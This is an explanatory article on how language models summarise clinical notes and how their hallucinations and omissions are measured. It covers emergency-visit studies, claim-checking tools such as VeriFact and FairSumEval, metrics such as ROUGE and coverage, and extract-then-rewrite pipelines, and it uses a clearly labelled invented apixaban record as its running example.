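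An earlier design, the *pointer-generator network*, had a separate mechanism for copying and was widely used for summarisation from about 2017. At every word, the network calculated a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of the probability went to words from its own vocabulary and how much to words in the source text, so it could reproduce a rare drug name that its vocabulary lacked. Large language models have no such mechanism, though they readily copy long passages when a prompt asks for it. With either design, the copied word can be right and the sentence around it wrong. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, reports that machine-written hospital courses contained incorrect claims and critical omissions even when most of their words came from the notes.

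### How rewriting saves words

There are only a few ways to shorten a record, and each can fail differently. The table uses the apixaban record, and all the sentences in the table are invented.

| Operation | Faithful version | Faulty version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging sentences | Apixaban, started on day 1, stopped on day 3. | Stable after a bleed, on apixaban and going home. | Wrong status |
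| Dropping detail | No bleeding after day 3. | Further bleeding, haemoglobin stable at 8.8. | Lost negation |
| Generalising | Anticoagulant stopped on day 3. | Anticoagulation on hold. | Unsupported plan |
| Ordering events in time | Atrial fibrillation on admission, bleed on day 3. | Admitted with atrial fibrillation and black stools. | Wrong time |
| Inferring a link | Apixaban stopped after a bleed. | Apixaban-induced bleed. | Invented cause |

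Replacing "stopped" with "on hold" implies that the team meant to restart the drug, but no note contains such a plan. The timing error is also serious because it puts the bleed before the first dose, which rules out apixaban as the cause. "Apixaban-induced" is the opposite error, since it states that the drug caused the bleed. That may well be true, but nobody documented it, and such a label can follow a patient for years and discourage doctors from prescribing the drug again. "After" would have conveyed nearly as much in the same space.

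Changing a single word can cause some of these errors. Shortening "No further bleeding" to "No bleeding" keeps the negation but wrongly implies that the bleed on day 3 never happened.

Real systems make similar mistakes. When Golchini and colleagues prompted GPT-4o without examples, it often attributed events from an earlier hospital stay to the current visit. They then added three similar cases to each prompt, each with a physician-written sentence. At NYU, attending physicians blamed many of the confabulations they noticed on awkward wording and events in the wrong order. A study of GPT-4o and Llama-3, reported by the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena, found medical summaries with content that was "incorrect or too general" for the source notes.

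### What physicians' summaries teach a model

Invented details may also come from the training data. Before general-purpose language models became common, researchers trained summarisers on pairs of notes and physician-written hospital courses. The physicians knew things that were not in the notes, so the models learned to produce statements without a source. Many statements in the Japanese discharge summaries that Ando and colleagues traced had no source in the notes.

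Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, measured the problem in MIMIC-III, the third version of the Boston database, and then tried to repair it. They matched each sentence of the physicians' hospital courses to one to five sentences in the notes. A sentence counted as supported if the notes contained all of its medical terms and an automatic similarity measure rated its meaning close enough to the matched text. Of about a million sentences, 59% failed. In one, the physician had written that a patient received two cough medicines, but the matched notes mentioned only an occasional cough.

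The researchers rewrote the bad examples because discarding them would have left much less training data. No set of corrected sentences existed, so they had a model corrupt the supported sentences by deleting phrases and swapping in drugs or diagnoses from similar sentences, then trained a second model to restore the originals using the notes. They ran this second model on the 595,300 unsupported sentences, generated ten candidate revisions for each and kept the one that scored best. They then trained summarisers on the original, filtered and revised references and compared the results.

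| Training references | Medical terms in the output with no match in the notes | Supported terms from the physician's summary that the output included |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Poorly supported references removed | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by copied source sentences | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, staying close to the source | 3.8% | 54.0% |
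| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

The third and fourth rows are relevant to the choice between copying and rewriting. Copied sentences are faithful by definition, but training on them produced a slightly less faithful summariser than training on carefully rewritten ones. The copied sentences also introduced clutter, such as note titles and long lists of vital signs.

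The gains are probably smaller than they appear in the table, because the researchers used the same kind of term matching to find the bad sentences and to score the results. One clinician rated three summaries for each of ten admissions. Average consistency with the notes was 1.5 out of 5 with the original references, 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with free rewriting. But the rewritten references gave the least coherent summaries, at 2.7 against 3.5 for the original.

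Matching terms also misses errors of status, such as whether a treatment is ongoing. In the revised cough sentence, the patient "was on BiPAP" (breathing support through a mask) when she reached the ward. The paper presents this as a supported revision. The matched notes mention BiPAP, but according to them she had already come off it and spent the night on ordinary oxygen.

Most current tools use a general model with a prompt and no training on local discharge summaries, so this source of error matters less than it did, but it still exists. Adams found in his 2024 thesis that Mistral and Zephyr, two open language models from 2023, were highly prone to adding unsupported medical terms after training on hospital courses. Physician-written examples in a prompt may have a similar but smaller effect if they contain facts the physician knew from the bedside.

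### Errors in 100 emergency summaries

Williams and colleagues give the most detailed account of the errors a general model makes when summarizing a single note. They randomly selected 100 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023, excluding patients who were admitted to hospital. For each visit, they gave one clinician's note to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 versions). The notes had a median length of about 800 words. Two emergency residents compared each summary with the note, section by section, and a senior physician settled disagreements where needed. The study did not include extractive or physician-written summaries, so its figures cover only how well generative summaries match their source notes.

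| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |
| Median length | 235 words | 370 words |

The longer summaries from the older model omitted relevant facts about as often as the shorter ones from GPT-4.

Inaccuracies and hallucinations were concentrated in the plan, which sets out what the next clinician should do. Several of GPT-4's inaccuracies were status errors like those in the table of operations. One summary presented the plan from a shift handover, to wait for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, as the final plan, although the final decision was that the patient could safely go home. Another advised a patient to arrange a colonoscopy that was already scheduled. Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries)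 and the history of the complaint (10%).

The most common type of hallucination behind the 42%, with 15 cases, arose because the study used notes from which the university had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with plausible words. Another 11 were specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, and seven were invented warnings about when to return to the emergency department, which often suited the patient's condition. When Williams and colleagues excluded the filled gaps and the invented follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

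Counting the invented advice as fabrication seems right for a discharge summary, because a family doctor will take "the patient should return if the headache worsens" as a record that someone told the patient so. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues, however, that strict counts of this kind treat ordinary clinical inference as fabrication.

A senior emergency physician then scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The mean score was 0.57 overall, 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. Three errors scored 4 or more, the level of possible permanent harm. In the worst, which scored 6, the summary filled a gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two summaries omitted a stroke alert and a measurement of pressure inside the eye. These scores are one physician's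 judgement of what could happen, and the study did not follow any patients.

### Errors counted sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported figures that look far lower. They worked for Tortus, a company that sells software for writing clinical notes, and their system worked from consultation transcripts, so the task was closer to taking notes than to summarising a chart. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. They classed an error as *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

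| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions, from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were much more likely to be major. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 contradicted something in the consultation, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 invented a cause. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, as were the errors in San Francisco.

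The 1.47% and 42% rates count different things. The 1.47% is a share of sentences, and the notes averaged 29 sentences, so about a third of them would contain at least one hallucination if the hallucinations fell at random. Tortus's own blog post, *Hardening The Shell*, also suggests that many notes are affected. It states that automatic correction raised the share of hallucination-free notes in live use from 34% to 86%. Software detected these hallucinations, so the count may include false alarms. The checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in what each study counted.

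The pooled rates also obscure large differences between prompts. One revised prompt required the model to record everything the patient denied and to mark missing information as unknown. Over 25 notes, this revision cut major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. A workflow that first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from it, produced far more errors than the simpler prompt, with 25 major hallucinations compared with four and 47 major omissions compared with 24. Like the staged summaries at NYU, this workflow added an intermediate text between the source and the final text.

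### How newer models compare

Both studies used models from June 2023, several generations behind those of late 2026. Invented content has since become rarer. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on artificial patient records and found hallucination rates close to zero for all ten. Rates could be higher on real records, which contain the pasted errors described earlier and may be less tidy.

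Omissions have been harder to reduce. With the best prompts, the ten models left out between 45% and 62% of the clinically relevant findings when they summarised a whole patient, and up to 79% when they wrote for a particular specialty. Any summary has to leave something out, and these figures depend on which findings the benchmark listed as relevant. But physicians in San Diego who read summaries of real charts also mentioned missing information 46 times in their comments, and hallucinations or errors five times. One of the five was serious, because the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when a cardiologist had recorded it as severe.

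Lin and colleagues looked for omissions in hospital courses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They trained software on 5,000 past admissions to recognize which sentences physicians tend to carry into a hospital course, then used it to list likely omissions from each new summary. Two physicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per admission as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher, since the reviewers saw only ten candidates from that software. It could also be lower, since one vote was enough and each candidate came with a short machine-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed the reviewers. Omissions are harder to catch than doubtful statements because nothing in the summary prompts the reader to check the notes.

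## Measuring copying and faithfulness

Software can measure copying exactly, because it only has to compare two texts word by word. Faithfulness is harder, because a program has to judge whether the notes support the summary's claims. Researchers have tried several methods, and each can miss errors a clinician would catch.

### Coverage and density

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined two measures of copying for news summaries that researchers later applied to clinical text. Their program starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words beginning there that also occurs in the source. It marks that run as a copied *fragment* and jumps to the next word after it. If a word does not occur in the source at all, the program counts it as new and moves on by one. *Coverage* is the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments, and *density* is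 the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero:

> Coverage = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|
>
> Density = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|²

Here |S| is the number of words in the summary, |f| is the number of words in a fragment, and the sums run over all fragments. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5.

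The table applies both formulas to the invented apixaban record. It treats the three notes as one text in date order and ignores capitals and punctuation. It covers the two sound summaries, the extractive one that left out the bleed, and the generative one that added a restart not found in the notes.

| Summary | Words | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive, sound | 18 | 11, 7 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
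| Extractive, omits the bleed | 15 | 11, 4 | 1.00 | 9.1 |
| Generative, sound | 17 | 3, 2 and five single words | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| Generative, invents a restart | 19 | 3, 2 and four single words | 0.47 | 0.9 |

The measures clearly separate copied summaries from rewritten ones but barely separate sound summaries from bad ones. Single-word matches mean little. In the last row, for example, the "5" in "restarted by day 5" counts as copied because the day 1 note contains "5 mg".

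With long records, accidental matches raise coverage because nearly every common word occurs somewhere in the notes, so density is more informative. In their 2023 study of hospital courses at Columbia, Adams and colleagues measured coverage of 0.88 for the physicians' paragraphs and 0.95 for their model's, a small difference. Density was 12 for the physicians and 39 for the model. Although the model was nominally abstractive, it copied in much longer runs than the physicians whose writing it was trained on.

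### Word overlap with a reference

ROUGE, the most common automatic score, compares a summary with a human-written reference instead of with the notes. Suppose a physician's reference reads "Apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed". The machine summary "Apixaban not stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed" contains all six reference words and adds only "not", so it scores 0.92 out of 1 on ROUGE-1. "Anticoagulant discontinued following GI haemorrhage" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

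The same thing happens with real reports. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) describes a chest X-ray that the radiologist summarized as "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue." A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The paper scored two alternative summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A false summary stating that "no pneumothorax is observed" scored 0.77, and a correct but wordier one scored 0.44. Counting the words by hand gives a smaller gap, about 0.80 to 0.63, but the false summary still scores higher.

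ROUGE is still a rough guide to content. When Zhang, Merck and colleagues trained a radiology summariser to maximise ROUGE alone, its score for getting findings right rose from 55.9 to 63.2 out of 100 on Stanford reports. Training it directly on the findings, using software that labels conditions such as pneumonia as present or absent, raised the score slightly more, to 65.9.

Whether ROUGE favours copying depends on how much the reference writers copied. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) tested this on news in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*. On CNN and *Daily Mail* references, which took 83% of their words from the article, a model that copied heavily scored 0.393 on ROUGE-1 and one that paraphrased more scored 0.197. On one-sentence BBC summaries, which used more new words, the copying model scored 0.203 and the other scored 0.483. Each model had been trained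 on one of the two styles, which confounds the comparison, but the results suggest that a high ROUGE score partly reflects how closely a system's writing resembles that of the reference authors. Clinical references often open with pasted text, so a summariser that pastes the same line will score higher for it even if the line is no longer true.

### Matching medical terms

Entity-based measures compare only medical terms, such as drugs, diagnoses and procedures. Software usually links each term to a standard vocabulary first, so that "GI bleed" and "gastrointestinal haemorrhage" match. *Precision* is the share of the summary's terms that appear in the source, and *recall* is the share of the source's terms that appear in the summary.

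This handles synonyms but not status or time. The apixaban record contains eight medical terms if one counts the electrocardiogram, palpitations, atrial fibrillation, apixaban, rate control, black stools, haemoglobin and the bleed. The accurate generative summary mentions three of them, so its precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/8. The summary with the invented restart has the same scores because "restarted" is not a medical term.

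Recall is more useful, since it gives some idea of what a summary omits. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports both kinds of check on 52 machine-written summaries of mental health records. A language model judge gave all 52 the top band for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims. An entity measure called MEDCON gave a precision of 0.725 and a recall of 0.519, so about half of the medical concepts in the source were missing from the summaries. The judge could not detect these omissions because it checked only the claims in the summaries. Low recall is not necessarily a fault, though, since MEDCON gives minor concepts the same weight as important ones.

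### Entailment models

An *entailment model* classifies whether one passage supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike word and entity matching, it can in principle handle negation. Given "Apixaban stopped" and "The patient is taking apixaban", it should return a contradiction.

Entailment models make many mistakes on clinical text. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) used one called RadNLI, which had classified 77.8% of 480 test pairs correctly, to check statements that summarisers had added. RadNLI labelled between 23.4% and 29.3% of these statements as contradicting at least one sentence of the radiologist's findings. Some of those contradictions are probably false alarms, because the model was wrong on more than a fifth of its test pairs and each statement was compared with several sentences. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) also notes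 that annotation quirks in clinical entailment data can inflate the models' test scores.

The result also depends on which passage the statement is compared with. The day 5 plan supports "The patient is taking apixaban" and the day 3 note contradicts it. A program that accepts a statement if any sentence in the record supports it will miss the error, but a program that rejects a statement if any sentence contradicts it will reject many true statements about treatments that changed during the stay.

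### Automatic scores against clinicians' judgements

Adams and colleagues tested how well such scores match clinicians' judgement. Six clinicians checked 29 hospital-course summaries, containing 245 sentences, against the 703 source notes. The researchers had highlighted the drugs, diagnoses and actions in each sentence, about 27 per summary. The clinicians marked 18% of these as mistaken in some way, or nearly five per summary. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each automatic score and the share of mistakes in a sentence, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

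| Score | What it measures | Correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability that a language model assigns to the sentence, given the source | 0.539 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning between sentence and source | 0.482 |
| Coverage | Share of words copied | 0.457 |
| Entailment | Whether the source supports the sentence | 0.453 |
| Best combination | Coverage, BARTScore and a new score trained on the others | 0.583 |

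Even BARTScore, the best single established score, explains only about 29% of the variation in clinicians' judgements (the square of its 0.539 correlation). Coverage did as well as the entailment model, although it ignores meaning, probably because this summariser copied most of its text and tended to make mistakes where it stopped copying. Coverage is therefore a fair proxy for faithfulness in this system but unreliable elsewhere. On the quarter of sentences that copied least, BARTScore's correlation fell to 0.30, while versions trained on clinical notes reached 0.42 and 0.43. Large language models paraphrase more than the 2023 system did, so scores that worked on its output may not work on theirs.

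The scores worked better when the program compared each summary sentence with a few closely matching sentences from the notes than when it used the whole record. But a short selection can leave out updates. Adams and colleagues point out that if the program retrieves an outdated laboratory value without the later ones, it will confirm a summary that repeats the outdated value.

The hardest errors to detect automatically were missing details about things the summary mentioned, and the easiest were content that was not in the notes. The study is small and covers one system and only patients with HIV, so the order of the scores could well change with another sample.

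### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence can be partly right, so newer methods split a summary into atomic claims and check each against the record. The generative summary with the invented restart is one sentence, but it contains six claims:

1. The patient had new atrial fibrillation.
2. Doctors started apixaban for it.
3. They stopped apixaban on day 3.
4. The patient had a gastrointestinal bleed.
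5. They stopped the drug after the bleed.
6. They restarted it by day 5.

The record supports five of these but not the last. A strict checker might also reject the second, because the day 1 note records the diagnosis and the drug without stating that one was the reason for the other.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated this procedure at Stanford with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The model first splits the summary into claims and every note in the chart into facts. For each claim, a search engine retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, with their dates and note types. The model then labels the claim *Supported*, *Not Supported* (contradicted or only partly supported) or *Not Addressed* (absent from the record). In one example, a summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The retrieved notes showed that doctors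 had inserted it for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim *Not Supported*.

The researchers tested the system on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, using both the physician's hospital course and one that Llama had written from the notes. They split the texts into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some atomic claims. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the standard, and additional physicians settled the cases without a majority.

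| Text written by Llama | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

In their abstract, Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for claims. When both are measured on the same unit, VeriFact is ahead on sentences and level on claims. Even then the comparison is uneven, because VeriFact is scored against a consensus of three or more people and the clinicians are scored against other individuals. A consensus removes some individual slips, so a single clinician would probably score higher against it than against a colleague.

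Agreement also tends to be high when most statements are true. Among the claims in Llama's summaries that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, the clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time, which is close to chance. Selecting statements that someone objected to will always lower agreement somewhat, but a drop this large suggests that clinicians do not share a clear standard for what counts as an error. An automatic checker that learns or copies their judgement will have the same weakness.

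VeriFact also treats the chart as true, so it may accept "on apixaban" if the search returns the pasted plan. It does not check for omissions. Llama wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims, so it may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. Splitting can also create errors that were not in the summary. One summary listed several tests that together showed no sign of three conditions, including an infection around the eye. Llama turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which that test cannot do.

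### Facts that the notes do not contain

Claim checking can also be applied to physicians' summaries, and the results cast doubt on using those summaries as the standard. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, introduced FairSumEval, which extracts the facts from a physician's discharge summary and a machine's, then checks whether the notes support each fact and whether the other summary contains it. They applied it to 200 MIMIC-III admissions, with machine summaries by Llama-3.3-70B and Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised for medicine. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, extracted and judged the facts.

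| Author of summary | Facts | Facts with identified support in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 33,522 | 6,301 (18.8%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10,417 | 6,814 (65.4%) |
| Med42-v2-70B | 11,900 | 7,560 (63.5%) |

"No identified support" means that the judge found no passage in the notes given to the summariser that stated every meaningful detail of the fact. A fact fails if even one detail is absent, for example if the notes give the drug but not the dose. The label does not mean that the fact is false or that the physician made it up, because physicians also draw on knowledge and documents outside the notes, as the Japanese discharge summaries showed. Here the summarisers also lacked the laboratory results and drug orders, and MIMIC-III has few notes from outside intensive care.

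The models could take only about 5,650 tokens of notes, so for 86 of the 200 admissions the researchers kept the earliest notes and dropped the later ones. This does not explain the result, because the physicians' share with support was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted.

The validation by clinicians was limited. Five clinicians each reviewed a different admission and judged whether four facts were supported by the notes and whether four appeared in the other summary. They agreed with the software on 19 of 20 judgements of each kind. With so few judgements, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. No two clinicians judged the same fact, so how often they would have agreed with each other is unknown.

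In a larger check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 797 support decisions without seeing the original labels and agreed with 88% of them. It disagreed with 14% of the "no support" labels and 10% of the "support" labels. If those rates held for the physicians' facts, Claude would have found support for about 28% of them instead of 18.8%. The gap between physicians and models would still be large, but the exact figure depends heavily on the judge.

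The method separates two reasons why a machine summary may differ from a physician's. Of the 6,301 facts in the physicians' summaries that the notes supported, Llama-3.3-70B included 2,091 and omitted 4,210, although the physicians' choice of facts is not the only reasonable one. Llama also missed nearly all of the physicians' unsupported facts, but it could have reproduced those only by guessing. About a quarter of Llama's own facts (2,657) appeared in neither the notes nor the physician's summary. Some of these may be fair inferences that a strict judge rejected, and others may be hallucinations.

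Dua and colleagues also measured the overlap between each physician's summary and the model's. They averaged the matches counted in the two directions, called the result *M*, and divided it by the number of distinct facts in the two summaries (the physician's facts plus the model's, minus *M*). For supported facts, pooling all Llama's admissions gives 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or 0.255. For unsupported facts, the average overlap was 0.030. ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with overlap in unsupported facts (0.49) than in supported ones (0.10). A summariser that scores higher on ROUGE may therefore be reproducing more of what physicians typically write without support in the notes, such as standard discharge advice.

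### Ratings by physicians

Clinicians can also rate a whole summary on a form. The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument was designed for notes written by people. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapts it to summaries written by language models. A group that included the University of Wisconsin and the health records company Epic Systems developed the new form, PDSQI-9. Its nine items cover citations, accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation, clarity, brevity, synthesis and stigmatising language. Most use a scale from 1 to 5.

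The form treats extraction and abstraction separately. On item 2, raters judge accuracy in extraction, meaning whether the summary's statements trace back to the notes without fabrication or distortion. On item 8, they first decide whether the notes called for abstraction and, if so, score how well the summary combines facts into a clinical picture. The form's example is a patient with a high blood sugar reading, a prescription for metformin and trouble keeping to a diet. A good abstraction would be "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes". A strict claim checker could well reject this, because none of the three facts states that one caused another. The same sentence could therefore earn a high mark on item 8 and count as an error in FairSumEval.

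Item 2 does not count repeating a provider's mistake from a note as fabrication or falsification, which is fair because the summariser cannot examine the patient. But the same item lists as a problem any statement that "was correct at one point but not at the time of summarization". Both rules apply to the day 5 plan in the apixaban record, because the physician mistakenly pasted in a statement that had been true on day 1. Two raters could therefore follow the form correctly and still score "on apixaban" differently.

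Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each summary covering three to five notes. Junior physicians typically took about 11 minutes per evaluation. To get a wide range of quality, the researchers instructed some models to make mistakes. The evaluation form distinguished the worst summaries from the best, but this was an easy test because the worst came from weaker models with these instructions.

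Agreement between raters varied by item. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.575 for the whole form. It was 0.765 for citations and 0.663 for brevity, but only 0.394 for accuracy and 0.308 for synthesis. The paper also reports a reliability of 0.867, but that describes the average of several raters' scores, which is steadier than any one rater's. The raters were unanimous on whether abstraction was needed for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. A hospital using the form would need several raters per summary to get a dependable accuracy score.

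### Why published error rates differ

The 42% and 1.47% hallucination rates for GPT-4 differed largely because the first was a share of summaries and the second a share of sentences. Errors can also be counted per claim. The apixaban summary with the invented restart is one sentence containing six claims, one of them wrong, so its error rate is 100% by summary or sentence but one in six by claim. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* notes that claim checking depends heavily on splitting the text consistently. If a program splits the same summary into twelve claims, the rate falls to one in twelve.

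*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports some of the lowest published figures. It describes entries to a contest in which systems turned conversations into consultation notes and a language model checked every claim against the source. The table compares these figures with rates from studies already described.

| Study | Text | Unit | Checked by | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
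| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | Whole summary | Physicians | 42% |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 notes from consultations | Sentence | Physicians | 1.47% |
| *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* | Contest notes from consultations | Atomic claim | Gemma 4 31B | 0.08–0.25% |
| Dua and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B discharge summaries | Atomic claim | GPT-OSS 120B | 34.6% |

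The last two studies use the same unit, but their rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. They tested different models on different tasks, with different rules for what counts as support. A consultation transcript contains nearly everything the note should say, while a discharge summary leaves room for advice and plans that may not be in the notes. The systems therefore can't be ranked by these rates.

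If each of the *n* claims in a summary has an independent probability *p* of error, the chance that the summary contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 60 claims and a 1% error rate per claim, this is about 45%. Sixty claims is a realistic length, since the Med42 summaries that Dua and colleagues tested averaged 59.5 facts and the physicians' averaged 168.

| Error rate per claim | 20 claims | 60 claims | 168 claims |
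|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 82% |

Errors tend to cluster, for instance in complicated stays, which lowers the share of summaries affected. If 1% of claims are wrong and summaries average 60 claims, the average is 0.6 errors per summary. If every faulty summary had six errors, only one summary in ten would contain any. Studies should therefore report the share of claims that are wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error, and the average number of claims per summary.

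Automatic checkers' warnings are also less reliable when errors are rare. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of the claims that the notes support, then on a 60-claim summary with a true error rate of 1%, it would raise about three false alarms on average, compared with 0.6 real errors. A clinician checking its warnings would find that most were mistaken, and a researcher who counted them all as errors would report an error rate about six times too high.

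## Combining extraction, rewriting and links to the source

A clinician can dismiss a checker's false alarm in seconds only if the screen shows the source passage behind each statement. An extractive summary consists of such passages, and hybrid systems are designed to keep that advantage while producing readable prose.

A clinician could want such a system to guarantee that the quoted words are in the notes, that they support the statement, and that the summary leaves out nothing important. Software can verify a quotation by searching the notes for it. Deciding whether the quotation supports the statement takes judgement, and omissions are even harder to catch.

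### Extracting first, then rewriting

In an *extract-then-abstract* pipeline, one program selects sentences from all the notes and another rewrites them as prose. Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, proposed it for discharge summaries, partly because a hospital stay averaged 64 documents, too many for the models of the time to process at once. They designed the extractor to select too much, since the rewriting stage could drop surplus sentences but not recover missing ones. A clinician who doubted the summary could go back to the extracted sentences, and from there to the original notes.

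Shing and colleagues used about 6,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III and trained separate models for seven sections of the discharge summary. The average section length ranged from 7 words for the chief complaint to 492 for the hospital course. Two of their five systems only extracted text. Two more passed the extract to BART, a language model from 2019, which rewrote all of it at once. The fifth rewrote each extracted sentence separately, so every sentence in its output had exactly one source sentence.

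The researchers scored the results by matching medical terms, and counted a term as correct only if it appeared in the notes, the physician's version and the system's output. Precision (*P*) was the share of the system's terms that were correct, and recall (*R*) was the share of the terms common to the notes and the physician's version that the system included. The researchers combined the two in a score called F₃, which treats recall as three times as important:

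> F₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

The table gives precision, recall and F₃ for three systems that share the same extractor.

| Section | Extract only | Each sentence rewritten | Whole extract rewritten by BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications on admission | 45.7 / 67.2 / 64.2 | 70.9 / 69.0 / 69.2 | 67.0 / 80.2 / 78.7 |
| Past medical history | 43.6 / 81.7 / 75.1 | 64.7 / 68.8 / 68.3 | 70.0 / 74.6 / 74.2 |
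| History of present illness | 27.6 / 88.8 / 72.7 | 40.8 / 82.2 / 74.6 | 67.4 / 64.7 / 64.9 |
| Hospital course | 15.3 / 69.7 / 51.4 | 20.4 / 52.9 / 45.6 | 34.1 / 23.6 / 24.4 |

Rewriting the whole extract improved both precision and recall for the list of medications. For the hospital course, it more than doubled precision but cut recall by two-thirds. Part of that loss is probably due to a 300-token cap on BART's output, well below the average length of what the physicians wrote.

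The ranking for the hospital course depends on how precision and recall are weighted. The plain extract ranks first on F₃, which favours recall. If the two counted equally, sentence-by-sentence rewriting would score 29.4, BART 27.9 and the extract 25.1. Shing and colleagues argue that clinicians can ignore surplus text more safely than they can do without a missing fact. But only 15% of the medical terms in the extracted hospital course were correct by this measure, and a busy reader may not finish a text like that.

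The system that kept one source per sentence could not merge sentences, so it kept more of the clutter, but it also retained more than twice as much of the hospital course as BART did. Every system in the study extracted first, so the results cannot show how the extraction stage affected the summaries.

A sentence linked to its source can still be wrong. One patient's notes recorded chronic kidney disease with a baseline creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) of 1.3. The system that rewrote sentence by sentence changed this to 1.5, although it had the most direct link to the source of the three systems. Both BART systems copied the number correctly. A score based on medical terms would probably not reflect the change, but a clinician who opened the extract would see 1.3.

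BART most often made up the phrase "no family history". Physicians had usually written something like "non-contributory" in the family history section, and the section was often blank in the earlier notes. A pipeline can produce a sentence even when it has extracted nothing.

A later system, *LCDS* (2025), restricts the model to the parts of a record that usually supply each section of the discharge summary. It identifies those parts by comparing past records with their summaries. Experts review the generated summaries against their sources, and their corrected versions become training data.

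### A template for heart failure

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested whether an extract-then-rewrite summary helps physicians find facts in a chart. They chose patients entering hospital with heart failure and drew up a template of what the admitting doctor needs to know. It includes the ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat), diuretic drugs, kidney and other laboratory results, and previous heart procedures. Their system has four steps:

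1. Software selects the latest discharge summary, admission note, outpatient note and heart ultrasound report from before the current stay.
2. GPT-4o, in its May 2024 version, extracts from each note whatever bears on each item in the template.
3. Software groups the extracts by item and labels each with the type and date of its note.
4. GPT-4o writes the summary from the labelled extracts. Its instructions tell it to point out disagreements between notes and to cite the type and date of each source.

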